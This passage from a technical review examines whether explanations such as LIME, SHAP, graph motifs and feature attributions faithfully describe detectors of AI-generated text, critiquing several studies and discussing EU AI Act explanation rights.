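The fall occurred with all three detectors, but it wasn't significant for any of them separately. The $p$-value of 0.006 comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many predictions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. The test treats the 216 predictions as independent, but they came from only 12 people, so the true uncertainty is larger than the $p$-value implies.

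Also, no group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so tiredness or second thoughts could have lowered accuracy in the last phase. These are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants who used SHAP and Anchor went through the same procedure without a similar fall.

The study also does not show which feature of LIME misled people. LIME lists ten words in a bar chart, while SHAP scores every word and adds a less familiar plot. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the difference in length contributed to the results. A short list may be easier to like and to overinterpret. In an example from Schoenegger's thesis, LIME explained DetectGPT's verdict on an answer about stock options with a list that included "options", "risk", "that", "to" and "for". It is hard to see how this list would help anyone with another text.

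People can also predict a detector's output without understanding how it works. The Guo detector was right on 99% of the texts, so anyone who could recognise ChatGPT's style could predict it well. Most of SHAP's small gain came from this detector, and those participants may only have become better at spotting ChatGPT. The researchers also note that, when giving their ratings, participants may have confused understanding the detector with understanding how human and machine texts differ.

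#### The researchers' advice

Schoenegger and colleagues advise against building these combinations of explainers and detectors, in their current form, into systems for untrained users. They still see some value in explanations for researchers exploring a model or dataset, and recommend SHAP for that purpose.

The advice about untrained users seems right even if LIME did no real harm, because none of the explainers produced a clear benefit and the most popular one had the worst result. These participants had also studied computer science, and most teachers and students would start with less relevant knowledge. The recommendation of SHAP is reasonable for fine-tuned detectors if researchers treat its highlights as leads to check. They can compare hundreds of explanations and test any pattern on new texts, whereas the participants, as Schoenegger points out, had few explanations and little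 time.

### Newer detectors and later user studies

ChatGPT generated all the study's machine-written texts by early 2023, and the detectors are old too. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) tested OpenAI's 2019 detector on 5,000 texts from ten public collections. The detector scored 0.777 on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. A recent Pangram model scored 0.911. Newer detectors may rely on different features, and an explainer that works on one RoBERTa model won't necessarily work on them. The explanation tests don't depend on a detector's design, so a vendor could run them on its own product.

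In a later user study, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025, *ExaGPT*) showed people a detector's verdict along with its evidence and asked them whether the verdict was correct. Half of the verdicts were correct, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. People were right 47.9% of the time with SHAP highlights from a RoBERTa detector, and 61.5% of the time with ExaGPT, the researchers' own detector, which shows similar passages from known human and machine texts.

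The study had only four annotators and 96 verdicts per detector, so each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The SHAP result is compatible with no benefit or a modest one. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, but the annotators faced much the same question as a teacher deciding whether to believe a detector. The highlights didn't visibly help the annotators, who all had a background in language technology, answer that question.

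Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied a closely related task, detecting fake product reviews. They showed 166 online shoppers two explanations for each of six reviews. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers. The other was a short list of reasons written by ChatGPT, such as contradictions in the reviewer's story. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better).

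Participants favored the written reasons on all six qualities in the questionnaire, with averages of 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Many found the highlights confusing or arbitrary. The six results are not fully independent, because answers about satisfaction, understandability, trust and help with decisions were almost perfectly correlated.

ChatGPT classified the reviews itself, so its reasons did not describe the detector that produced the highlights. Naveed and colleagues based its instructions on cues that ten people mentioned in interviews about how they recognise fake reviews, and also told it to give a convincing and trustworthy explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reasons were faithful, and they did not ask participants to predict either system's decisions. The shoppers' preference, like the high ratings for LIME, is therefore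 evidence of plausibility.

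## Do subgraphs explain a text detector better than highlighted words?

There is no good evidence yet that subgraphs explain a text detector better than highlighted words. The strongest claim that they do comes from *LM²OTIFS* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; retitled *Towards Structurally Explainable Machine-Generated Text Detection* in July 2026), which presents a graph-based text detector and explains its decisions with sets of linked words called motifs. The motifs beat LIME and SHAP highlights in a removal test, but the motifs and the highlights explained two different detectors, so the test can't show which kind of explanation is better. The graph detector also ignores word order, so a motif that looks like a phrase may join words from opposite ends of an essay.

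### From texts to a graph

LM²OTIFS follows an older text classifier called TextGCN and puts all its training texts into one large graph. It works as follows:

1. Create a node for every different token and a node for every document.
2. Link each document to the tokens it contains.
3. Link two tokens if they occur near each other in the training texts more often than chance would predict.
4. Train a GNN to classify the document nodes as human or machine.
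5. Run GNNExplainer on the trained network and keep the edges with the highest mask values as the motif.

Step 3 uses pointwise mutual information (PMI). A window of 20 tokens slides along the training texts. If $p(i)$ is the share of windows that contain token $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both $i$ and $j$, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

PMI is zero when two tokens appear together in exactly as many windows as expected by chance. The table shows the calculation for four pairs in an invented corpus with 1,000 windows.

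| Pair | Windows with each | Windows with both | Expected by chance | PMI | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleep" and "apnea" | 50 and 40 | 20 | 2 | 2.30 | Yes |
| "sleep" and "the" | 50 and 900 | 43 | 45 | −0.05 | No |
| "sleep" and "a" | 50 and 800 | 42 | 40 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Two words used once each, ten places apart | 20 and 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 3.22 | Yes |

Every positive value becomes an edge of weight 1, so "sleep" is linked to "a" as strongly as to "apnea". The last row shows that a single coincidence is also enough to create an edge. This makes the graphs very dense. The one for medical questions in HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers, has about 8,100 nodes and two million edges. Keeping the PMI values as edge weights lowered average accuracy on HC3 from 0.97 to 0.95.

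### What a motif can and can't show

A new text adds only a document node and its links to tokens, while the links between tokens come from the training texts. The detector's output therefore depends only on which tokens the text contains, not on their order or how often each appears. For example, "The doctor treated the patient" and "the patient treated the doctor" produce the same graph and the same output.

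This affects how people should read the motifs, which Zheng and colleagues show by colouring linked words in the text. In GPT-4's answer to a question about sleep apnea, the motif links "ob" with "sleep", which they interpret as "obstructive sleep". In an answer to the same question by Davinci, an older OpenAI model, it links "disorder" with "sleep", which they interpret as part of "sleep-related breathing disorder". Both phrases occur in the answers, but the detector would have given the same output if "sleep" had been in the first sentence and "disorder" in the last, and the motif could still have linked them.

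A motif can involve words that are missing from the text. Information passes from token to token before it reaches the document node, so when a word is in the text, the words that usually appear near it in the training texts can influence the score whether or not the writer used them.

The paper describes two levels of motif. Word-level motifs contain the highest-ranked tokens directly linked to the document, so they are much the same as highlighted words. Only the higher-order motifs, which include links between tokens, could show something that highlights don't. Zheng and colleagues conclude from examples like the two above that GPT-4 forms dense, globally connected structures while Davinci relies on more local phrases, but a few examples can't support such a general claim. The question had also mentioned obstructive sleep apnea, so a human answer would probably contain the same phrase.

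Zheng and colleagues also counted how often human and machine texts contain the tokens and links in the top 0.05% of edges. Human texts had more tokens per link, for example 1.16 against 0.47 for machine texts on the medical questions. They take this as a sign that links between words matter more for detecting machine text. The difference nearly disappears on two collections from the M4 dataset, at 0.22 against 0.21 for how-to articles and 0.47 against 0.46 for Reddit posts.

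### A theorem about accuracy

The paper contains a theorem about which detectors can be more accurate. The theorem does not cover explanations, so even a correct proof would not show whether motifs are faithful.

The theorem compares two classes of detector. A sequential detector uses the training texts to estimate how likely each token is after the preceding ones, up to a maximum context length $T$, and applies a rule to those estimates and the text being classified. A graph detector applies a rule to node vectors computed from a graph of tokens and texts. According to the first half of the theorem, for every sequential detector there is a graph detector with the same accuracy. In the proof, the edge weights record every position of every token in the training texts, so the graph contains all the information the sequential detector had.

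The second half states that graph detectors can do strictly better than sequential ones. In the proof's example, texts are long random strings of the words "a" and "b", except that human texts always end in "a" and machine texts in "b". A graph detector can record the final word and classify every text correctly, but according to the proof a sequential detector can't, because the final word lies beyond its context length.

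However, the paper's definition lets a sequential detector's rule use the whole new text. In this example, the rule could be to check the last word, which is right every time. The same problem arises for any two sources of text, because the best possible classifier is some rule applied to the text, and the definition allows sequential detectors to use any such rule. No graph detector can therefore beat the best sequential one, so the strict inequality is false as stated. The 2025 version prints a strict inequality. The retitled version prints $\ge$ but still describes the improvement as strict, and with $\ge$ the second half adds almost nothing to the first.

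The researchers may have meant that sequential detectors can use the text only through their probability estimates. The example would then work for graph detectors in general, but LM²OTIFS itself would fail on it. Almost every long random text contains both "a" and "b", so every document node would have the same two links, and the detector would be right half the time.

### Detection accuracy

LM²OTIFS is very accurate on texts like those it was trained on. The table compares it with two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, and a trained one, DeTeCtive.

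| Average accuracy | LM²OTIFS | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | DeTeCtive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT texts, same domain as training | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Texts from eleven other models, same domain | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT texts, new domain | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The first two rows favour LM²OTIFS because Zheng and colleagues trained it on the same kind of text as each test set, while the zero-shot detectors had no such training. For the third row, they trained it on one kind of text and tested it on others. Accuracy fell to 0.59 when it was trained on how-to articles and tested on Reddit posts, and to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it was trained on book summaries and tested on recipes.

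These results suggest that much of what the detector learns is specific to one subject or format. A motif that fits its decisions on medical answers might be irrelevant to its decisions on student essays.

### Removing edges from one detector and words from another

To test faithfulness, Zheng and colleagues removed edges from the graph by motif ranking, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the detector's accuracy. On HC3, removing the top 20% of edges lowered accuracy by more than 15% on average, while removing a random 20% left it unchanged. When they removed the lowest-ranked edges first, accuracy stayed higher than when they removed edges in random order.

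On the medical questions, though, the motifs did no better than random ones. Average accuracy along the removal curve, where lower is better, was 0.97 for medicine, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 in the other three domains. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the evidence in medical answers is spread over many nodes and edges, so removing some of them has little effect.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the motifs with four other explanations. LIME and SHAP explained RoBERTa-QA, a detector fine-tuned on HC3. GLTR highlights words according to how predictable they are under GPT-2, so it doesn't depend on RoBERTa-QA. For the fourth, GPT-4o rated each word's importance, given the text and RoBERTa-QA's score. Removing the top 20% of words lowered accuracy by less than 10% with all four. They conclude that motifs are more effective.

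The size of the drop depends on the detector as well as the explanation, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a word-based detector flags any text that contains at least 10 of 60 suspicious words, and a 100-word text contains all 60. Even with a perfect ranking, the verdict changes only after 51 words are removed, so removing the top 20% has no effect. Suppose a graph detector flags a text only if five particular edges, out of 100, are all present. If an explainer ranks just one of those five in its top 20, removing the top 20% changes the verdict. This explainer therefore scores better than the perfect word ranking, even though it missed four of the five edges.

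It would help to compare each explanation with random removal from the same detector's input. The paper does this for the graph detector, but its random baseline scores edges, so it can't show how RoBERTa-QA responds to losing random words. RoBERTa-QA's predictions may have been hard to change in this test. The baseline matters because, in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, masking random words did as much damage as masking SHAP's top words.

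Removing a fifth of a graph's edges also differs from removing a fifth of a text's words, because those edges may include every link between the text and its words. A text with 100 different tokens has 100 such links, while those tokens may have thousands of links to other tokens. If an explainer ranked the 100 document links first, removing the top 20% of edges would cut the text off from the graph. The detector would then have to give every text the same answer, so its accuracy would be about 50% on a balanced test set. The explainer would get an excellent score even though its explanation amounts to "all the words".

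Random removal is a weak baseline for the same reason, since most of the edges it removes are links between tokens. A stricter baseline would randomly remove the same number of document links and the same number of token links as removing the motif does.

Deleting edges may also produce graphs unlike those in training. Xu Zheng and several of the same co-authors had proposed the corrected fidelity measures to reduce this problem, but the reported test uses ordinary removal curves.

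### Stability of the motifs

Zheng and colleagues varied the penalty for large motifs from 0.001 to 0.5 and found that the average removal score on HC3 stayed at 0.80 or 0.81. The score is stable, but the motifs may not be, since two different motifs can have the same score. The score's stability is also partly expected, because the penalty mainly affects how many edges a motif keeps, while the removal test uses only the order of the edges.

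They also trained the detector five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most one percentage point on each HC3 domain. These runs tested the detector's verdicts, but the paper doesn't report whether the motifs stayed the same. It also doesn't report rerunning GNNExplainer on a fixed detector or making small edits to a text.

Those tests matter because replacing one word in an essay typically removes one document link and adds another, and Li, Pang and colleagues found GNNExplainer fragile under changes of that size. Their graphs were different, so the effect here could be smaller. Reordering an essay can't change its motif if the explainer's random seed is fixed, but only because the detector ignores order.

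### A fairer comparison

To compare subgraphs with highlighted words, researchers would have to explain the same detector with both. LM²OTIFS is suitable for this, because LIME and SHAP need only a detector's outputs. Both methods could delete words from a text, let LM²OTIFS rebuild the document's links, and record the new score.

The comparison also needs a common unit. Researchers could turn each motif into a ranking of words by adding up the mask values of the edges that touch each word. They would then delete the same number of top-ranked words for each method, with randomly chosen words as a baseline, and compare how much the detector's confidence drops. If motifs did no better than SHAP on this test, they would have no advantage for finding important words.

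They might still show how words work together, which a list of scores can't do. For two words A and B in a text $x$, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = f(x) - f(x \setminus A) - f(x \setminus B) + f(x \setminus \{A, B\})$$

where $f$ is the detector's score and $x \setminus A$ is the text without A. Take the crude detectors from earlier that check for "delve" and "tapestry". If either word is enough for a score of 1, then $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If the detector needs both, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If each word independently adds 0.5, $I = 0$. SHAP gives both words 0.5 in all three cases.

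Researchers could compute $I_{AB}$ for pairs of words that a motif links and for equally important pairs that it doesn't. If the linked pairs had larger interactions, whether positive or negative, that would be good evidence that the links show something about the detector that highlighted words leave out. Otherwise, the links would only reflect which words tend to occur together in the training texts.

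The same study should repeat each explanation with new seeds and after one-word edits. It should also include a user study, since Zheng and colleagues report none. A diagram of linked words could be harder to use than highlighted text, even if it is more faithful.

A simpler check would be to train the detector without any links between tokens. Zheng and colleagues varied the direction and weight of the edges, the tokenizer and the window size, but kept those links in every version. If accuracy stayed near 0.98 without them, the links would contribute little to detection, and a motif built from them would explain little of it.

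### Other graph-based detectors

Most other graph-based detectors offer accuracy but don't explain their decisions. Valdez-Valenzuela, Gómez-Adorno and Montes-y-Gómez (2025), in *Text Graph Neural Networks for Detecting AI-Generated Content*, report that a GNN on text graphs outperformed traditional classifiers. *AI-Generated Text Detection using ISGraphs and Graph Neural Networks* describes a system that uses grammatical links between words and came second of 27 in a 2025 competition. Gupta and Li (2025), in *Seeing Through the Mask*, hide parts of a text, have a language model fill the gaps, and link keywords in the original and the reconstruction by similarity. All three abstracts emphasise performance, and none mentions explaining a decision.

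Some related work comes closer to explanation. *Threads of Subtlety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) had already looked for "discourse motifs", recurring patterns in how the parts of a text relate to one another. These describe how human and machine writing differ in general. *Non-Existent Relationship* (Wu, Wang and Wu) compares the people, places and things in a text, and the relations between them, with a graph of known facts. A reader could at least check a false relation, although people make factual mistakes too. *DependencyAI* (Ahmed and Hammond, 2026) replaces the neural network with a classifier that uses only the labels of grammatical relations, and ranks those labels by importance to show which constructions separate human from machine text.

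The detector in Park and Kim (2026), *Relational Over-Regularization*, comes with a theory of what gives machine writing away. Its nodes are sentences, and its edges join neighbouring sentences and any pair with a similarity above 0.6. Each edge also carries a deviation,

$$\delta_{ij} = \mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_j) - \bar{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average similarity of all pairs of sentences in the document. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.7, the deviation is 0.2. Park and Kim argue that language models produce bursts of high similarity, for example when a new paragraph restates the topic. This would make a readable explanation, because the detector could point to the two sentences that repeat each other.

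Park and Kim's experiments give little sign that the detector depends on this feature. Accuracy was 97.14% with the deviation and 96.97% without it. The share of human texts wrongly flagged rose from 1.57% to 1.65% without it, which they interpret as evidence that the deviation prevents false accusations. But the standard deviation of that share across training runs was more than 0.3 percentage points, so a difference of 0.08 points is well within ordinary variation. The model still had the similarity itself as a separate feature and may have recovered some of the missing information from it.

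The theory also doesn't hold for all texts. The detector missed 61.64% of GPT-5 texts, in which the similarity between consecutive sentences varied less than in human writing. It wrongly flagged 25 of 100 BBC news articles, which Park and Kim attribute to journalists' habit of restating the topic. If they are right, an explanation that highlighted the repeated sentences would be faithful to the detector even though the verdict was wrong.

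## What do explanations reveal about what text detectors have learned?

Explanations show that some text detectors rely on features such as the number of paragraphs, which can depend more on formatting than on who wrote the text. Explanations are therefore useful for finding a detector's faults, but much less useful for justifying an accusation that a machine wrote a text, because even a faithful explanation shows only which features the detector used.

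Suppose a company trains a detector on long human essays and short AI-written ones, and the detector learns to flag any text under 250 words. A teacher then runs it on a class's answers to a question with a 200-word limit, and it flags every answer. SHAP attributes each verdict entirely to length. This explanation is faithful to the detector, but it gives no reason to think that any student used AI.

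The strength of a feature as evidence depends on how common it is in each kind of text:

$$\text{odds of AI, given the feature} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{human})}$$

If 90% of the AI texts and 20% of the human texts in the training data are under 250 words, AI texts are 4.5 times as likely as human texts to be that short. In the class, every answer is short, so the ratio is 1. If one answer in ten is AI-written, using the training ratio would raise the probability that each answer is AI-written to 33%, when it should stay at 10%. SHAP scores with the training data as the baseline can't reveal this mistake. With the other students' answers as the baseline, length would score zero, because the detector treats all the answers' lengths the same.

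### Detectors built from 30 features

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) looked for faults of this kind in detectors that receive 30 measurements of a text instead of its words. These include the number of paragraphs, the share of pronouns and the gzip ratio (the text's compressed size divided by its original size). The researchers trained four standard classifiers on each of two datasets from 2025 competitions. PAN-CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers more kinds of writing, including Wikipedia and Reddit.

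The best F1 was 0.9734 on PAN-CLEF and 0.8025 on COLING. The table gives the range over the four classifiers. The last row gives the F1 of a program that labels every text as AI, calculated from the share of AI texts in each test set.

| Trained on | Tested on PAN-CLEF | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN-CLEF | 0.955–0.973 | 0.672–0.766 |
| COLING | 0.781–0.828 | 0.755–0.803 |
| Nothing (labels every text as AI) | 0.78 | 0.77 |

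Every classifier trained on PAN-CLEF had a lower F1 on COLING than this trivial program. The classifiers trained on COLING did about as well on PAN-CLEF as on COLING, which Pudasaini and colleagues attribute to COLING's greater variety, difficulty, or both. But of these classifiers, only logistic regression clearly beat the trivial program on PAN-CLEF. F1 can hide such failures because it doesn't count human texts correctly labeled as human. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, likewise found that the ranking of detectors varied greatly with the dataset and the metric.

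Results on texts from newer language models were also uneven. The best PAN-CLEF classifier missed 23.3% of GPT-5.2 texts but less than 1% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 3.4% of GPT-5.2 texts and 18.4% of Gemini 3 Pro texts. This test contained no human texts, so a classifier with a low miss rate may simply be flagging almost everything.

### Different features in different datasets

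On the PAN-CLEF dataset, SHAP ranked part-of-speech diversity highest, a measure of how evenly a text uses nouns, verbs and other word classes. On the COLING dataset, the number of paragraphs ranked highest, followed by the gzip ratio. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns specific to each dataset, since a general sign of machine authorship should matter in both.

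However, the averages they report suggest that they measured part-of-speech diversity differently in the two datasets. They define it as the Shannon entropy of the word classes, which can't exceed 5.7 bits even with 50 classes. Human texts average 2.3 on PAN-CLEF but 12.0 on COLING, and the COLING figure looks more like a count of the classes in the text. If the classifiers received these values, the most important PAN-CLEF feature had a different meaning on COLING, which could account for part of the fall in F1. A SHAP plot would not reveal the problem, because the feature has the same name in both datasets.

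Another result suggests that at least some of what the classifiers learned applies beyond one dataset. Without any new training data, combining the four PAN-CLEF classifiers gave an average F1 of 0.946 on a third dataset, Ghostbuster, compared with 0.640 for the one that had done best on PAN-CLEF.

### Which texts the detector got wrong

Pudasaini and colleagues then examined the errors of their best COLING classifier, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), on 10,000 texts.

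| | AI, flagged | Human, flagged | Human, cleared | AI, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 6,141 | 2,753 | 967 | 139 |
| Paragraphs, median | 1 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| Gzip ratio, mean | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.724 |
| Gzip ratio, median | 0.510 | 0.548 | 0.518 | 0.557 |
| Words, mean | 243 | 221 | 421 | 177 |
| Words, median | 198 | 171 | 212 | 183 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts, yet these counts give an F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1, the competition's official measure, averages the F1 scores for AI and human texts and would be only 0.61.

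The researchers' first explanation for the errors is paragraph count. The typical wrongly flagged human text had one paragraph, like the typical AI text, while the typical cleared human text had 17. Paragraph count also differed most in SHAP score between the wrongly flagged human texts and the missed AI texts. The software counts paragraphs by line breaks, so pasting an essay into a form that strips them could make it look more machine-written. Removing the line breaks from the 967 cleared texts and rerunning the classifier would test this.

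Their second explanation, the gzip ratio, is less convincing. They argue that the classifier associates low ratios, meaning highly compressible text, with AI. The mean ratios fit this account, but the median human text wrongly flagged as AI was less compressible than the median human text that was cleared. Very short texts probably distort the means, since gzip adds a fixed amount of data to every file and can even make a short text larger.

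The third explanation for the errors is length. Wrongly flagged human texts were 47% shorter on average than cleared ones, and missed AI texts were 27% shorter than flagged ones. The medians differ by only 19% and 8%, so length probably explains fewer errors than the averages suggest. But the most common length was 34 words among wrongly flagged human texts and 14 among missed AI texts, so the researchers' recommendation of a minimum text length seems sensible.

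### Why SHAP works better on named features

SHAP has an easier task with 30 measurements than with raw text. It doesn't have to produce a text with missing words, because it can replace a measurement with values from other documents. For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature $j$ is simply

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_j$ its value and $\bar{x}_j$ its average. Fast exact algorithms also exist for decision trees, so random sampling need not affect the result. Readers can understand the explanation more easily too. Anyone can check that an essay has one paragraph, whereas few people would know what to make of a highlighted "the".

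Correlated features remain a problem. Several of the measurements, including the numbers of words, punctuation marks and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), rise with the length of the text. Suppose $W$ is the number of words and $S$ the number of stopwords, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and that they are almost always equal. For a short essay with $W = S = -1$, three detectors would give these SHAP scores:

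| Detector's formula | Word count | Stopword count | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.4W$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $-0.4S$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $-W + 0.6S$ | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The three detectors give nearly the same output for every real text, but their explanations differ. The second explanation seems to be about style, and the third suggests that having few stopwords made the essay look more human. Each explanation is faithful to its own formula, but only the sum of the scores, 0.4, is the same for all three. Scores for groups of related features are therefore safer to interpret than scores for single features.

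Even the scores for groups of features depend on which other features the detector receives. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), stylistic features, especially lexical diversity, received most of the SHAP credit until the researchers added features based on probabilities, and then most of the credit shifted to those.

Correlated features also complicate Pudasaini and colleagues' comparison of datasets. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining a model on the same data can change how such features rank. Training repeatedly on one dataset would show how much of the difference between PAN-CLEF and COLING is due to the data.

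### Finding a detector's faults

A developer can average explanations over many texts, form a hypothesis and test it. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, averaged SHAP scores over 50 AI-written news articles that a RoBERTa detector had correctly flagged. "If", "interested" and "questions" scored highly, which they attribute to language models often ending articles with an invitation to get in touch. Deleting those endings and rerunning the detector would test this explanation.

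The same detector wrongly flagged only one of 1,199 human news articles, but 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions. Morloher and colleagues suggest that it mistakes formal writing with little variation for machine writing, but acknowledge that they did not measure the variation. Their SHAP evidence comes from a few individual texts. In one, "John", "original" and "an" all scored exactly 0.0149. SHAP's Partition Explainer probably stopped before separating these words, in which case the scores don't show what each word contributed. The researchers propose averaging over all 339 errors, which would be more informative, especially if compared with the 1,661 introductions correctly classified as human-written.

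Text detectors may also use typography as a shortcut. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only surface cues, such as curly quotation marks, dashes, formatting marks and stock phrases. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. Other detectors could therefore perform fairly well using such cues, though this doesn't prove that they use them. A developer can check whether a detector relies on typography by standardising the typography of every test text and measuring how much accuracy falls.

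Mistakes in individual explanations do limited harm in this kind of work, because a wrong hypothesis should fail when the developer tests it. They can do more harm to a student facing an accusation, who doesn't have the protection of such a test.

### Do highlights give teachers additional evidence?

Rehman and Islam's *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, a paper for an August 2026 workshop, presents a detector that highlights influential words. They write that the highlights provide "additional evidence" for educators reviewing flagged work. However, they report no removal test or random baseline for the highlights, and they leave user studies to future work. In Schoenegger and colleagues' user study, people predicted detectors' outputs less accurately after seeing LIME's explanations, so it is not safe to assume that the highlights help educators.

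The 20 most influential words are not reassuring either, since they include "system", "background" and "Lemay". A surname is unlikely to be a general sign of machine writing, and this one may come from just one or two documents. Rehman and Islam nevertheless conclude from their analysis that the detector learned meaningful linguistic distinctions "rather than superficial artifacts".

Their dataset gives a reason to doubt this. The human texts came from a collection whose makers had removed surplus line breaks and converted special characters, such as curly quotation marks, to plain ones. Rehman and Islam left the texts from LLaMA and Claude almost as the models had produced them. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise formatting. It reached 98.46% accuracy in a test with Claude texts after training only on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA texts, but this doesn't rule out that possibility,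 because the Claude texts differed from the human ones in the same way.

Even faithful highlights would not be additional evidence that a machine wrote the text. The detector has already used the highlighted words to compute its score, so a teacher who counts both the score and the words counts the same evidence twice. But highlights can give a teacher a reason to discount the score. If "in conclusion" raised the score, and the teacher had told the class to use that phrase, the score is weaker evidence.

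Rehman and Islam themselves caution that the highlights don't prove AI authorship, and advise against relying on the detector alone in misconduct cases.

### Justifying one accusation

To use an explanation against a student, an institution would first have to show that the explanation is faithful to the detector's decision on the student's text. It could change the feature the explanation cites, check whether the verdict changes, and compare the effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the text. It would also need to know how often the feature occurs in AI answers to the same assignment and in answers written by students with similar backgrounds. Finally, it would need evidence that doesn't come from the detector, such as drafts or a conversation with the student about the work.

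Pudasaini and colleagues say that institutions should not treat detector results as forensic proof. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend requiring tests on the kind of text in question and explanations of individual results, and banning automatic punishment. Their own COLING results suggest that the tests matter more than the explanations. Their classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 human texts, and "this text has only one paragraph" could be a faithful explanation for many of them.

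### What EU law lets people demand

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that used the system, not its supplier, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Probably no one can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification rules for education and other listed uses until 2 December 2027.

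Even then, the right may not cover essay detectors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude checking submitted essays for plagiarism from the category that covers monitoring students during tests. This does not settle the question, because the guidelines were still a draft for consultation when published in May 2026. The Act also has a separate category for systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which might cover a detector whose result affects a grade. If the right applies, a list of highlighted words would probably not satisfy it, because the institution must explain both its decision and the software's part in it.

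## Are text detectors designed to be explainable more trustworthy?

A text detector is easier to trust if it computes its verdict from the explanation it shows. Of four detectors designed to be explainable and published in 2026, one built with sparse autoencoders comes closest to doing this. However, a language model names the concepts it shows, and some of the names are wrong. No user study has tested any of the four.

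The aim of explanation by design is a verdict of the form

$$\hat{y} = g(e(x))$$

where $x$ is the text, $e(x)$ is the explanation that users see, and $g$ is a rule simple enough to follow. A black-box detector never uses its LIME or SHAP scores, so they can misdescribe it. In this design, the verdict can't depend on anything outside $e(x)$. The step from the text to $e(x)$ may still involve a neural network, however, and users may misunderstand what $e(x)$ contains.

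ExaGPT, the detector that did better than SHAP highlights in a small user study, has this form. Koike and colleagues designed it to search a store of human and machine texts for passages that match or resemble those in the new text. It classifies the text by whether it has more in common with the human passages or the machine ones, and shows users examples of those passages. LM²OTIFS does not have this form, because GNNExplainer finds its motifs only after training.

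### Named features in a tree model

*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that computes 22 features of a text and combines them with XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many decision trees. Fifteen features describe style and readability, such as average word length. Six measure how predictable the sentences are to a language model, and the last is the score of a separate neural detector. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, then divides the output among the features, and the language model Gemma 4 describes the largest contributions in words.

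The system reached an F1 of 0.9685, compared with 0.7988 for labelling every text as AI. It wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts (5.3%) as AI. The test texts came from the same generators and subjects as the training texts, so the system could perform worse on other kinds of text.

NotAI.AI computes its verdict from the 22 features, but it produces the feature contributions and the written explanation afterwards. The instructions to Gemma 4 include typical ranges for each feature. Users can check a feature such as word count, but the rule that uses it may make little sense to them. For example, as a text grows from 150 to 500 tokens, its length counts first towards AI, then human, then AI, then human again. This pattern probably reflects the training texts rather than how people write.

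The two most influential features are the average predictability of the sentences and the neural detector's score. If an explanation cites the neural detector's score, the user still doesn't know why the detector gave that score. The neural detector gave 27.6% of the human texts a score of at least 0.5.

#### What the model judges checked

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used two other language models to judge whether 500 of the written explanations were faithful to the evidence Gemma 4 had received. One model rated 98.6% of them faithful and the other 94.5%. The evidence consisted of feature values and TreeSHAP contributions, so the test checked whether Gemma 4 had described the contributions correctly. The two models didn't run the detector and couldn't check whether the contributions were a good account of it.

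The crude detector flags any text that contains "delve" or "tapestry". If a text contains both, an explanation that attributes half of the score to "delve" would pass the judges' test, even though the detector would still flag the text if "delve" were deleted.

NotAI.AI's interface also lets users subtract a feature's contribution from the output. For the crude detector, subtracting the 0.5 for "delve" would leave 0.5, but running the detector on the text without that word would still give 1. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues display a warning that the adjusted score does not predict the detector's output without the feature.

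The judges also disagreed about which explanations were faulty. They gave the same overall answer in 93.8% of cases, but two judges who passed explanations at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree about 93% of the time. Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.103. One judge came from the same family of models as the writer, and 46 of the other judge's 500 answers were unusable.

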